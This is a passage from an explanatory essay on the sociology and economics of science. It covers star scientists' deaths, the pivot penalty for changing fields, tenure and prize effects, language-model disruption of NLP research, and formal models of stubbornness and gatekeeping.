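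The stars whose deaths made the most difference were up to date in their work. Azoulay and colleagues compared the age of the subject keywords on each star's papers with the age of those on other papers in the subfield. Where the star's keywords were newer, non-collaborators' papers rose by 21% after her death, compared with 7% where they were older. Two other measures showed the same pattern, though with smaller gaps. The rise was also larger in subfields that had been less active in the years before the death. So outsiders may have been staying away from subfields that were slowing down while the star was still ahead of her colleagues.

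*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) goes too far in describing the study as "empirically confirming Planck's claim" about funerals. The stars in the study need not have opposed anything, most of the newcomers were not beginners, and there was no new theory for anyone to accept. The study is instead evidence that eminent scientists keep others out of their fields, though it shows that outsiders enter after a star's death more clearly than it shows why.

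Azoulay and his co-authors have become more cautious. In the abstract of a 2018 draft, they concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", though they added in the text that stars were probably not a net negative for science. The published abstract omits that remark, but the paper still concludes that its results lend credence to Planck's quip.

### What a field loses

A subfield that attracts better-cited newcomers after its star dies also loses the papers she would have written, so a rise in other people's output doesn't mean that the field is better off. The average star had written about 15% of the papers in each of her subfields, and the team's counts leave those papers out. Suppose a subfield would have produced 100 papers had she lived, 15 of them hers. If everyone else writes 5% more after her death, their 85 papers become about 89. The subfield then has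 about 11 fewer papers than it would have had, though more of those by other people are highly cited. This calculation is rough, since a star might have slowed down as she aged.

The 20.7% fall in the work of the star's collaborators is only within her subfields, whereas the 5 to 10% fall in *Superstar Extinction* covers all their work. The figures are compatible. If a collaborator does a third of her work in the star's subfields, a 20.7% fall there reduces her total by about 7%. Collaborators also lose what the economists Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell call team-specific capital in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018). This is what people build up by working together and cannot take to a new partner, so it resembles sunk expertise. A collaborator who has spent ten years learning how to work with one person loses that investment when the person dies, even if her technical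 skills are as useful as before.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined which collaborators lose most when a leading scientist dies. They studied 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and measured how similar each co-author's expertise was to the deceased scientist's by comparing the journals they published in. Co-authors with very similar expertise produced less high-quality work after the death, and the decline lasted. The number of papers fell more for co-authors with very similar or very different expertise than for those in between. Si and Wang suggest that similar co-authors lose a source of ideas and unspoken know-how, while distant ones lose a specialist they cannot easily replace.

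Their result complicates the view that surviving collaborators act as gatekeepers. The people closest to the star's approach have the strongest reason to defend it, but their best work also suffers when she dies. If newcomers then produce more of the subfield's highly cited papers, this may be partly because its existing specialists have become weaker competitors.

It is also unclear what the newcomers gave up. Azoulay and colleagues report that non-collaborators' total output did not rise, and infer that their papers in the star's subfields replaced work they would have done elsewhere. But that analysis covers only people already active in the star's subfields before her death and, as the appendix acknowledges, leaves out the new entrants, who produced most of the growth. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a change in output of about 10% in either direction. The entrants may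 have abandoned equally good projects in other fields, or they may have had ideas worth more in the star's field.

### Beyond the life sciences

Inside Higher Ed reports that Azoulay chose the life sciences mainly because they receive so much federal research funding, and partly because it costs less to set up a new biologist than a new physicist. That difference in cost may limit how far the results apply. If a field depends on a particle accelerator, the people who control access to it can decide who succeeds the star, and insiders are likely to benefit. Mathematicians often work alone, so an outsider to their field may not need anyone's permission.

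The team could test this only within medicine. In subfields that rely on large clinical trials, which need a lot of organisation and money, non-collaborators' papers rose by 9%, compared with 10% in other subfields. This suggests that high costs do not necessarily keep outsiders away, though the estimate for clinical trials is imprecise and a trial is much easier to set up than an accelerator.

The finding about outsiders still seems to rest mainly on the original 452 deaths. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the team's subfields but treats a star's death only as a control variable. Si and Wang studied a separate set of deaths but looked only at collaborators.

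None of those deaths occurred in company laboratories or in a field as young as AI alignment. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping could help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. The prospect of leading a field might also encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one. They could not test either possibility, because they studied subfields that already had an established star, and they declined to draw policy conclusions.

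## What does changing fields cost, and what leads established scientists to do it?

Newcomers to the subfields of star scientists who had died wrote unusually well-cited papers, even though scientists who move into a new area usually face a "pivot penalty", meaning that their papers are cited less. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this penalty across most of science in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. Established scientists face it too, and those who still change direction tend to be able to withstand a few worse years or to have old work that has lost its value.

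### How far a scientist has moved

Hill and colleagues compare the journals a paper cites with the journals its author cited over the previous three years. The size of the pivot is

pivot = 1 − Σ*ab* / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

where *a* is the number of times the new paper cites a given journal, *b* is the number of times the author's recent papers cited it, and each sum runs over all journals. The fraction is called the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if it cites none of them, so a pivot runs from 0 (no move) to 1 (a complete one).

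Suppose that over three years the biologist who grows protein crystals has cited a crystallography journal 80 times and a biochemistry journal 60 times. Her new paper cites the biochemistry journal 30 times and a microscopy journal 40 times. The top of the fraction is 60 × 30 = 1,800 and the bottom is 100 × 50 = 5,000, so the similarity is 0.36 and the pivot is 0.64. But she might use the microscope and still cite mostly earlier crystal structures, say 40 papers from the crystallography journal and 30 from the biochemistry journal. Her pivot would then be 0, even though she had given up the method she spent twenty-five years on.

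The score can also overstate how far a researcher has moved. One researcher whom Hill and colleagues use as an example scored 0.95 for work on forecasting the spread of COVID-19. The researcher's recent papers included one on the mathematics of urban crime and another on "viral processes on networks". Crime and infection can both be modelled as processes in which each event makes further events more likely, so the move was probably smaller than the score suggests. By comparison, someone who had studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18.

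A pivot of 0.5 is ordinary. Papers in a broad field new to their author, out of 22 such fields, had an average pivot of about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for other papers.

### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Their main measure of impact was whether a paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) gives the figures in the first row of the table, and the rest come from the study's supplement.

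| Measure | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | 30% above | 55% below |
| Average citation rank, out of 100 | 58th | 36th |
| Preprints that became published papers within five years | Nearly all | About two-thirds |

The last row means that citation counts for published papers understate the risk. If a third of the boldest papers never appear in a journal, the chance that such a paper is highly cited falls from 2.2% to about 1.5%.

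Some of the gap exists because people who often make large pivots differ from people who rarely do. For example, they might be less able or have worse jobs. Comparing each researcher's papers with her other papers removes any such difference that stays constant. In this comparison, her smallest pivots are 2.1 percentage points more likely than her average paper to be highly cited, and her largest pivots are 1.8 points less likely. The gap is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points across all papers.

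A newcomer may also have trouble getting into good journals because editors there don't know her. When Hill and colleagues compared only papers by the same person in the same journal, the penalty was about a quarter smaller than when they compared all of each person's papers in the sample. Journal placement therefore seems to explain some of the penalty, but not most of it. Even within a journal, readers may pay less attention to an unfamiliar name.

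The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of all papers, and the three largest are all in computing. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and databases list each year's proceedings as a new journal. A researcher who attends the same conference every year can therefore seem to keep changing subject. The larger computing fields show the usual penalty, but the exact pivot sizes measured there are less reliable than those in biology.

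### Do senior scientists pay more?

Senior scientists may change fields less often than junior ones simply because the penalty for doing so is much larger for them. Hill and colleagues tested whether the penalty varies with career age by fitting a linear model to papers published in 2010. The penalty grew by 1.6% of its starting size with each year of a scientist's career. They call this increase small, but over thirty years it adds up to about half the starting penalty. The table shows the chances of a highly cited paper that their model implies.

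| Career age | No pivot | Complete pivot | Penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10.2% | 3.8% | 6.4 |
| 10 years | 11.2% | 3.7% | 7.5 |
| 20 years | 12.2% | 3.7% | 8.5 |
| 30 years | 13.3% | 3.7% | 9.6 |

Experience raises scientists' chance of success if they stay in their area, but not if they move to an entirely new one. After such a move, someone with thirty years' experience does about as well as a beginner. This is what we should expect if scientists lose their sunk expertise when they move, although those who move later have more of it to lose.

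The model compares different people, though, and those still publishing after thirty years are a selected group. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the estimated penalty for a complete pivot instead fell with experience, from 5.0 points in the first three years of a career to 3.7 in years four to nine and 3.1 from year ten. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the penalty shrinks, but they don't suggest that it grows.

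*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* also compares the same researchers at different times. When researchers were one standard deviation more specialised, their papers received about 25% more citations each. This reward was smaller for more experienced researchers, but it remained positive at every career stage the study covered. Changing fields therefore seems to carry a penalty throughout a career, and the penalty doesn't seem to grow dramatically towards the end. If senior scientists move less than junior ones, the pivot penalty is probably not the main reason.

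### Does moving cause the penalty?

A scientist may change fields because her work is already going badly. A fall in impact would then have the same cause as the move, rather than result from it. Hill and colleagues therefore studied scientists who had an outside reason to move because they had relied on a paper that was later retracted.

The study compared 18,505 scientists who had cited a paper at least twice before it was retracted, but had not written it, with scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's pivots grew by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and its members' chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

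This is good evidence that losing the basis for one's work leads to both larger pivots and less impact, but weaker evidence about how much the pivots themselves lower impact. If retractions lowered impact only by making people move, a complete pivot would lower it by 0.7 / 0.037, or about 19 points. Among papers by the same person in 2010, however, a complete pivot was associated with a fall of about 5 points. Either forced moves reduce impact unusually sharply, or retractions also harm people who stay where they are, for example because readers lose interest in the whole line of work.

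A smaller test supports the second explanation. In 2015, a large project tried to repeat 100 psychology studies published in 2008, and 64 did not replicate. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64 studies. Their pivots grew by only 0.014, but their chance of a highly cited paper fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the growth in pivots, as before, implies that a complete pivot would lower the chance by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but such small moves probably did not cause all of the fall.

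COVID-19 gave scientists a reason to move to a new topic. Physics World reports that the team compared 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The papers were too recent for citation counts, so the team judged their impact by the journals that published them. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but less the further their authors had moved. This penalty appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers and about 90% for other papers from that year. Some of that difference may be chance, because many fields had few COVID-19 papers.

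Before *Nature* published the study, The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of a draft titled *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2021). According to Kao and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), the evaluator praised the data but thought the draft had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journal preferences might explain the results.

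The published supplement addresses some of this. The penalty remains when the team uses 154 fields instead of journals, and it is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years. They did not rule out changing journal preferences. The penalty has grown over time in 88% of fields.

The doubt about benefits is harder to answer, because the study scores each paper separately. Suppose the biologist moves completely to a new subject, writes two papers that nobody cites, and then does the best work of her life there. Only the two uncited papers count as large pivots. By the time she succeeds, her recent papers are on the new subject, so her best work counts as that of someone who did not change subject. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they compared each paper with all of the author's earlier work, but her later papers would have smaller pivots than her first ones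 by that measure too. The pivot penalty therefore measures the disadvantage of arriving in a new subject, and is weak evidence of whether moving was worthwhile.

### Students who change discipline

If the penalty for changing fields came only from abandoning years of specialised work, people who had not yet specialised should not face it. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) looked for the penalty in 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

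Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower grades, so the team compared people with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds who had applied to the same programme in the same year. An average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.3% of the overall admission rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

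These applicants had no established careers, reputations or networks to lose by moving, but they lacked training in the new subject and perhaps seemed like outsiders. A penalty at this stage means that some of the difficulty senior scientists face when they move comes from being new to the field. The penalty is small, however, and it may understate the difficulty of a real change of discipline. The team measured distance by the language of research abstracts, and the most common of the larger moves was from physics to astronomy. Many astronomers start in physics, and few of them would say they had changed fields.

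A recommendation letter from someone in the target field seems to help a great deal. An average change of subject lowered applicants' chances of success by about 1.1 percentage points without such a letter and by about 0.3 with one. This difference was not statistically significant on the team's main measure of distance, but it was on the other two. The letters may reassure committees, or applicants who have them may already have worked in the new field and would have been safer choices anyway. Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the pivot study, made a similar suggestion for established scientists, telling Physics World that institutions could pair those who move to a new field with scholars already established there.

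After admission, a student who had made an average change of subject was about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time than a similar student who had not. The two groups had similar numbers of publications and citations, and those who changed subject were no more likely to be exceptional. Xiang and colleagues do not claim that changing subject caused the slower graduation. But if committees admit only the strongest applicants who change subject, as the admissions results suggest, the true disadvantage may be larger than these comparisons show.

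### Why outsiders did well after a star's death

These results seem to contradict the newcomers' success in the star-death study, partly because they measure how well each move turns out, whereas that study counts what a subfield gains. Suppose a scientist's paper has a 4% chance of being highly cited if it is in a new subfield and a 7% chance if it is in her old one. If a star's death raises the number of outsiders' papers from 100 to 150, the subfield gains two highly cited papers on average, even though the newcomers would have done better by staying in their old subfields.

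That can't be the whole answer, because about a third of the extra papers ranked in the top 5%. The newcomers also chose to enter after a star's death, and presumably many already had an idea that they thought would succeed once the star was gone. Hill and colleagues, by contrast, average over everyone who moved, including people whose grants ended and people whose earlier work had collapsed. The newcomers' success therefore doesn't show that a typical scientist would do well by moving.

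Many of these outsiders may also have barely moved by Hill and colleagues' measure, because each subfield was so narrow. The imaging specialist who took up a question about yeast, for example, would have a pivot near zero if she kept citing her usual imaging journals. Wang similarly suggests that scientists who want to move anchor their new work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one.

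Nobody seems to have measured how far the scientists who entered a field after a star's death had moved from their earlier work, which would show how much of the contradiction is real. Until someone does, the best reading is that a field can gain from outsiders even when most of them would do better to stay in their own fields.

### How much money it takes

Funders who want scientists to work on something new usually offer grants for it. The economist Kyle Myers studied these grants at the NIH, the main US funder of medical research. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the NIH typically sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications.

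Scientists mostly apply for funding when the topic is already close to their own. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) concludes in its published abstract that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of money. According to an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits this figure, so it is better treated as a rough indication.

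Grant size matters, but similarity to a scientist's existing work matters much more, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. A funder who announces money for a new topic will therefore mainly attract scientists who already work on similar topics. That may be good enough if the aim is to get the work done, but it is a poor way to get scientists to move to a distant field, such as from crystallography to brain tumour research.

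Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. But if those scientists would have been just as productive on their own topics, the funder has gained good work on its chosen subject at the expense of good work elsewhere. His results cover scientists in general, so they don't show whether money moves senior scientists more or less easily than junior ones.

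During the pandemic, established scientists moved into COVID-19 research without waiting for dedicated grants. Hill and colleagues found that in 82% of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 had longer careers on average than other authors in the field, and in 83% their earlier work had more impact. Yet COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a grant, however far their authors had moved. Senior scientists may have responded quickly because the problem was urgent and they already had staff and equipment they could redirect. Or people who run large laboratories may have been more likely to appear on at least one COVID-19 paper because they put their names on more papers of every kind.

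### Prizes, patient funding and tenure

The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, is open only to mathematicians under forty. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared winners with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards, the winners published less and began working on topics they had not studied before.

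According to *Prizes and Productivity*, an NBER summary of the research, about half of the fall in output came from the winners' greater willingness to experiment, since a paper in an unfamiliar area takes longer to prepare. Success made these mathematicians more likely to leave the work that had made them famous. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reputation ties scientists to an approach, though a medallist's reputation may be so secure that a few failures can't damage it.

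Mathematicians can change fields relatively easily because they don't need new equipment or staff. The study also warns that other prizes may have different effects, since Fields Medal winners are young enough to have decades left to use what they learn. A prize won at sixty-five gives the same security but leaves much less time to benefit from learning a new field.

Funding can provide similar security without a prize. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds biologists instead of specific projects. The institute supports them for at least five years, reviews them leniently the first time and gives those it drops a period of reduced support. NIH grants are usually shorter and pay for a project the scientist has described in advance. The study compared the institute's investigators with other biologists who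 had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

The institute's investigators wrote highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and the subjects of their work changed more. They also wrote more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones, as we would expect if they were taking more risks. But the institute chooses people it thinks will do exceptional work, and it pays them generously. The economists made the comparison group as similar as they could, but they could not fully separate the effect of the institute's patience from the effects of its money and selection.

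Tenure, a permanent university post that professors usually receive after several years on trial, gives the same kind of protection to far more people. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi and colleagues (2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics in fifteen disciplines. The academics' output rose until just before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology but fell in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. In both groups, professors produced more novel work and fewer highly cited papers after tenure.

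The design helps separate career age from everything else that changes over a career. Academics get tenure at different career ages, and their work changed with the year of tenure instead of at one fixed age. This suggests that the permanent post, or something that comes with it, was responsible. For example, new professors may have postponed risky projects until they could no longer lose their jobs over them. Universities may also grant tenure when someone's run of successful work is at its height, in which case the later decline in highly cited papers would partly be a return to normal.

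Ordinary publication records are consistent with this. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive 10% of scientists switch topics less than others in the first twelve years of their careers and more afterwards. Scientists who switch early may do so because their first topic went badly, while those who switch later may be successful enough to try something else. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that switching has the same causes at every career stage.

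The results on tenure, prizes and funding together suggest that security makes scientists more willing to change direction. Senior scientists don't necessarily change more overall, since most have less time left and more specialised skills. But the results do imply that employers and funders can influence some of a senior scientist's caution.

### When the old work loses its value

Scientists also move when staying becomes less attractive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States, with expertise concentrated in certain areas of mathematics. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from the areas that received many of the émigrés.

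Competition for journal space and jobs seems to have mattered more to them than the chance to learn from the arrivals, who knew results that few Americans had seen. This is roughly the reverse of the star-death study, because people already in an area left when strong rivals arrived. It also shows that established specialists can change direction when conditions in their area get worse, even if nobody has proved them wrong.

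Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had a more drastic effect on researchers in natural language processing, the study of how to make computers handle human language. These researchers had built separate systems for tasks such as translating, summarising or answering questions. A single model, trained to predict the next word across huge amounts of text, could now do many of these tasks when given a short instruction, so much of the researchers' skill in designing specialised systems lost its value within a few years.

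For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers at different career stages. Many saw a familiar cycle in which a new method produces a rush of easy improvements, further improvements become harder to find, and researchers start looking for something else. The field had already moved from hand-written rules to statistics in the 1990s, and from statistics to neural networks in the 2010s, so its older members had seen earlier expertise lose value. But the interviewees also described changes without a clear precedent, including how much the field had come to depend on a small amount of shared software.

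*When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (2025), John Pavlus's oral history for Quanta Magazine, includes an account by Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2020 he tried the language model GPT-3 on problems that his doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years, and he described the experience as a career crisis. He could test the new method himself in an afternoon, so he did not need younger researchers to persuade him that it worked.

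That makes language processing an unusually easy case for switching fields. In the earlier microscope example, the biologist had to weigh two poor years against later gains. A language researcher could start using one of these models almost at once, while the return on her old methods was collapsing. Both changes make switching worthwhile even for someone close to retirement. But building such a model cost far more than a university could pay, so many researchers who changed direction ended up studying systems built by companies.

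Neither set of interviews measures how many people changed direction or whether older researchers were slower to do so. Interviewers can also reach researchers who are still active and willing to talk about the change more easily than those who gave up and left, so these accounts probably make adapting look easier than it was.

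## Does a field lose when its senior scientists hold out?

Language researchers who dropped their old methods for large models probably chose well for themselves, but a field can suffer if all its members make the same sensible choice. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that the best way for a community to divide its effort may differ from what its members would do if each followed the evidence, so he welcomes some holdouts. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists still hoped to revive phlogiston, and Priestley was probably unreasonable to be one of them, but he helped give the theory every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s Alexander du Toit went on developing Wegener's theory of continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Their colleagues could not be sure at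 the time that Priestley was wrong or that du Toit was right.

The case against holdouts is that some of them also decide who else gets to do research.

### Spreading people over rival methods

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of crystals or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystals are the better bet. In one version of his example, the chance that a method succeeds is

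*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *n* is the number of people working on it, *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are ten chemists, *p* is 50% for crystals and 30% for models, and *k* is 0.3. Suppose also, as Kitcher does, that the two methods cannot both succeed.

| Chemists using crystals | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
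|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 62% |
| 6 | 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | 62% |

Putting everyone on crystals, the better method, is the worst of these choices, because the tenth person on crystals adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success, while the first person on models adds nearly eight.

The chemists can spread out without anyone being stubborn. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all ten work on crystals, each has a 4.8% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to models would have a 7.8% chance. Ambitious chemists will keep switching until three are building models, which leaves the field's chance of success about one percentage point below the best possible. Michael Strevens makes a related argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give credit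 for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and he explains this rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes. The rule works especially well when a second success would add little to the first. If the pursuit of credit already spreads people out, a field has less need of holdouts.

Ambition does not lead scientists to switch methods when the new method needs several people to make progress. Suppose four people are enough to give either method its full chance of success, but one person working alone has less than a sixth of that chance. A chemist who switches from crystals to the other method alone lowers her chance of the prize from 5% to 4.7%, so she stays. If the head of a laboratory moves four people together, each has a 7.5% chance of the prize, and the field's chance of success rises from 50% to 80%. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can make a community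 more flexible. By the same reasoning, a senior holdout with a laboratory can keep an unpopular method going where one scientist working alone could not.

A field benefits when its scientists spread their work across approaches, even if they agree on which is most promising. A chemist can think that studying crystals is more likely to succeed and still build models because too few others are doing so. Kitcher points out that this would be an odd choice for someone who wanted only to reach the truth herself, but it makes sense for someone who wants her community to reach it. Stubborn belief is a less reliable way to spread the work, because it keeps people on their current approach whether or not others are neglecting it. Priestley's persistence was useful because nearly everyone else had abandoned his approach. When most of a field's senior scientists hold out, their approach already has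 many people working on it, so their persistence doesn't provide the same benefit.

If a field does need someone to stay with an old method, a senior expert often loses the least by doing so. The protein biologist with five years left would produce slightly more by staying with crystals than by learning to use the microscope, so her field would keep a variety of methods without losing any output. Her students would lose more by staying, because they have whole careers in which the better method could make up for the effort of learning it.

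### How stubbornness can save the better method

Kevin Zollman, the philosopher who treats Planck's principle as folk mythology, published a model in 2010 in which stubbornness can help a field. His example was the stomach ulcer. Doctors had long considered both excess acid and bacteria as possible causes. In 1954 a prominent specialist named Palmer reported that he had examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory, which was reasonable given such a large and careful study, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes most ulcers.

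An invented example shows how this happens in the model. Three doctors, Ana, Ben and Cara, can treat ulcers with an acid drug, which helps 50% of patients, or an antibiotic, which helps 60%, but they don't know these rates. Each starts with beliefs that work like a record of past patients, and in each round treats ten patients with whichever drug has the better record. For the acid drug, all three start with 2 successes in 4 patients. For the antibiotic, Ana and Ben start with 3 in 4, so they use it, while Cara starts with 1 in 4, so she uses the acid drug.

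In the first round, the antibiotic does badly by chance. It helps only 2 of Ana's patients and 5 of Ben's, while the acid drug helps 5 of Cara's. The doctors share their results and add them to their records, which now all put the acid drug's success rate at 7 in 14, or 50%.

| Doctor | Antibiotic's record at the start | After the first round | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 in 4 (75%) | 10 in 24 (42%) | Acid drug |
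| Ben | 3 in 4 (75%) | 10 in 24 (42%) | Acid drug |
| Cara | 1 in 4 (25%) | 8 in 24 (33%) | Acid drug |
| Ana, if stubborn | 75 in 100 (75%) | 82 in 120 (68%) | Antibiotic |

Because nobody is using the antibiotic, nobody learns more about it. Ana and Ben will return to it only if a run of failures brings the acid drug's observed success rate below 42%.

If Ana starts out stubborn, as in the last row, the same bad luck barely changes her view and she keeps using the antibiotic. If the antibiotic then helps 6 patients in every 10 and the acid drug helps half, Ben goes back to the antibiotic after three more rounds and Cara after four. The antibiotic could also have stayed in use if Ben had not heard about Ana's patients, because his record for it would have been 8 in 14, or 57%, and he would not have switched.

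Ana happened to be stubborn about the better drug. If Cara had been the stubborn one and had credited the antibiotic with 25 successes in 100, she would have needed results from more than 250 typical antibiotic patients before changing. That would be bad for her own patients, but Ana and Ben could continue without her. The model also doesn't distinguish stubbornness from a well-informed expert's strong prior evidence, since it represents both as a long record.

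In Zollman's simulations, scientists chose between two methods whose success rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials a round for up to 10,000 rounds. Groups with weak starting beliefs did better if each member heard from only a few others, while groups with very strong starting beliefs did best if everyone heard everyone else's results. Groups with strong beliefs and limited communication often failed to agree. Stubbornness therefore helped most when everyone shared their results, and groups needed disagreement to last for a while and then end.

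Later tests cast doubt on how often this matters. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's models with a wider range of settings. They compared groups that shared everything with groups in which each scientist heard from two neighbours. When ten scientists each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points once the methods succeeded 50% and 51% of the time, and disappeared at 50% and 52.5%. The advantage was also small in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's tiny difference between methods, groups that shared everything found the better method in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The groups with limited communication always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

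Rosenstock and her colleagues tested the effects of communication, not stubbornness, and they recommend stubborn or exploratory scientists as a better remedy than ignoring good data. But their results also limit the case for stubbornness. When a group that shares everything almost always finds the better method, a stubborn scientist can make almost no improvement. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which a mixture of research styles helped only when the problem was hard enough.

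### When holdouts choose their successors

In Zollman's model, every scientist has a permanent place in the field and nobody can stop anyone else from working. The economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat (2018) dropped those assumptions in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, which imagines a field with a better theory and a worse one. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's theory and keep it for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent post.

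Candidates with the better theory tend to do better work, so an unbiased judge would reject them less often. But judges also lean slightly towards people who share their theory. Call the strength of this bias *b*. A judge who holds the better theory is less likely, by the proportion *b*, to reject a candidate who shares it, and less likely by the same proportion to accept one who doesn't. A judge who holds the worse theory leans the other way just as strongly. The better theory is certain to win, however few supporters it starts with, if

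*w* − *v* ≥ *b* / (1 + *b*)

where *w* and *v* are the chances that unbiased judges would reject a candidate with the worse theory and one with the better theory. With no bias, any difference at all is enough. With a bias of 10%, the difference must be at least 9.1 percentage points.

Suppose the bias is 10% and unbiased judges would reject 50% of candidates with the better theory. The table compares a field with weak tests, where unbiased judges would reject 55% of candidates with the worse theory, and one with slightly stronger tests, where they would reject 60%.

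| Share of tenured scientists with the better theory | Better-theory candidates who get posts | Worse-theory candidates who get posts, weak tests | Worse-theory candidates who get posts, stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 49% | 43% |
| 40% | 49% | 46% | 41% |

With weak tests, the better theory loses ground if it starts with 10% of the tenured scientists and gains ground if it starts with 40%, with the dividing line at about 24%. With the stronger tests, it gains ground from any start. Weak tests are therefore a serious problem for new ideas, which usually begin with few supporters. The worse theory can win even if its supporters are no more biased than anyone else, because more of the scientists judging the work support it.

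Retirement doesn't affect which theory wins in this model, because it removes supporters of both at the same rate. The old generation trains most of the new one and chooses who stays, whereas Planck expected the new generation to grow up familiar with the new truth.

The model assumes that scientists never convert. Akerlof and Michaillat cite Kuhn in support, although Kuhn thought that most scientists could be persuaded. About three-quarters of the British scientists in Hull's sample accepted evolution within ten years, which would be impossible in this model. The assumption is less of a problem when evidence is weak, because scientists then have less reason to convert, but outsiders will also find it hardest then to tell which theory is worse.

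The historical examples are mixed. Michaillat's *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* describes Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy in a downturn could produce more than people would buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists forgot it until the Great Depression, when John Maynard Keynes put forward a similar theory. Crocker's article had still appeared in the first issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but economists ignored it, which is a different obstacle from being refused a post.

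Scientists have resisted discoveries in many other cases. Bernard Barber, a sociologist at Columbia University, published "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" in *Science* in 1961. According to its subtitle, which the biologist Joshua Lederberg quotes in his letter *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), resistance by scientists had not received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological sources of resistance. Later writers have reported that Julius Robert Mayer had trouble publishing an early version of the first law of thermodynamics, and that some journal editors and referees resisted papers on discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes.

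These cases show that scientists sometimes obstruct good work, but not that they obstruct it more than bad work. Like the studies of theories that were eventually accepted, they leave out wrong claims that referees rightly rejected and any good ideas that opponents permanently suppressed.

### Doing research and judging other people's

The arguments for and against holdouts are about different activities. Zollman's stubborn scientist chooses what she works on, and everyone sees her results, while Akerlof and Michaillat's biased scientist chooses who else may work in the field. A senior scientist can do both, so she may help her field through her research and still harm it when she sits on a hiring committee.

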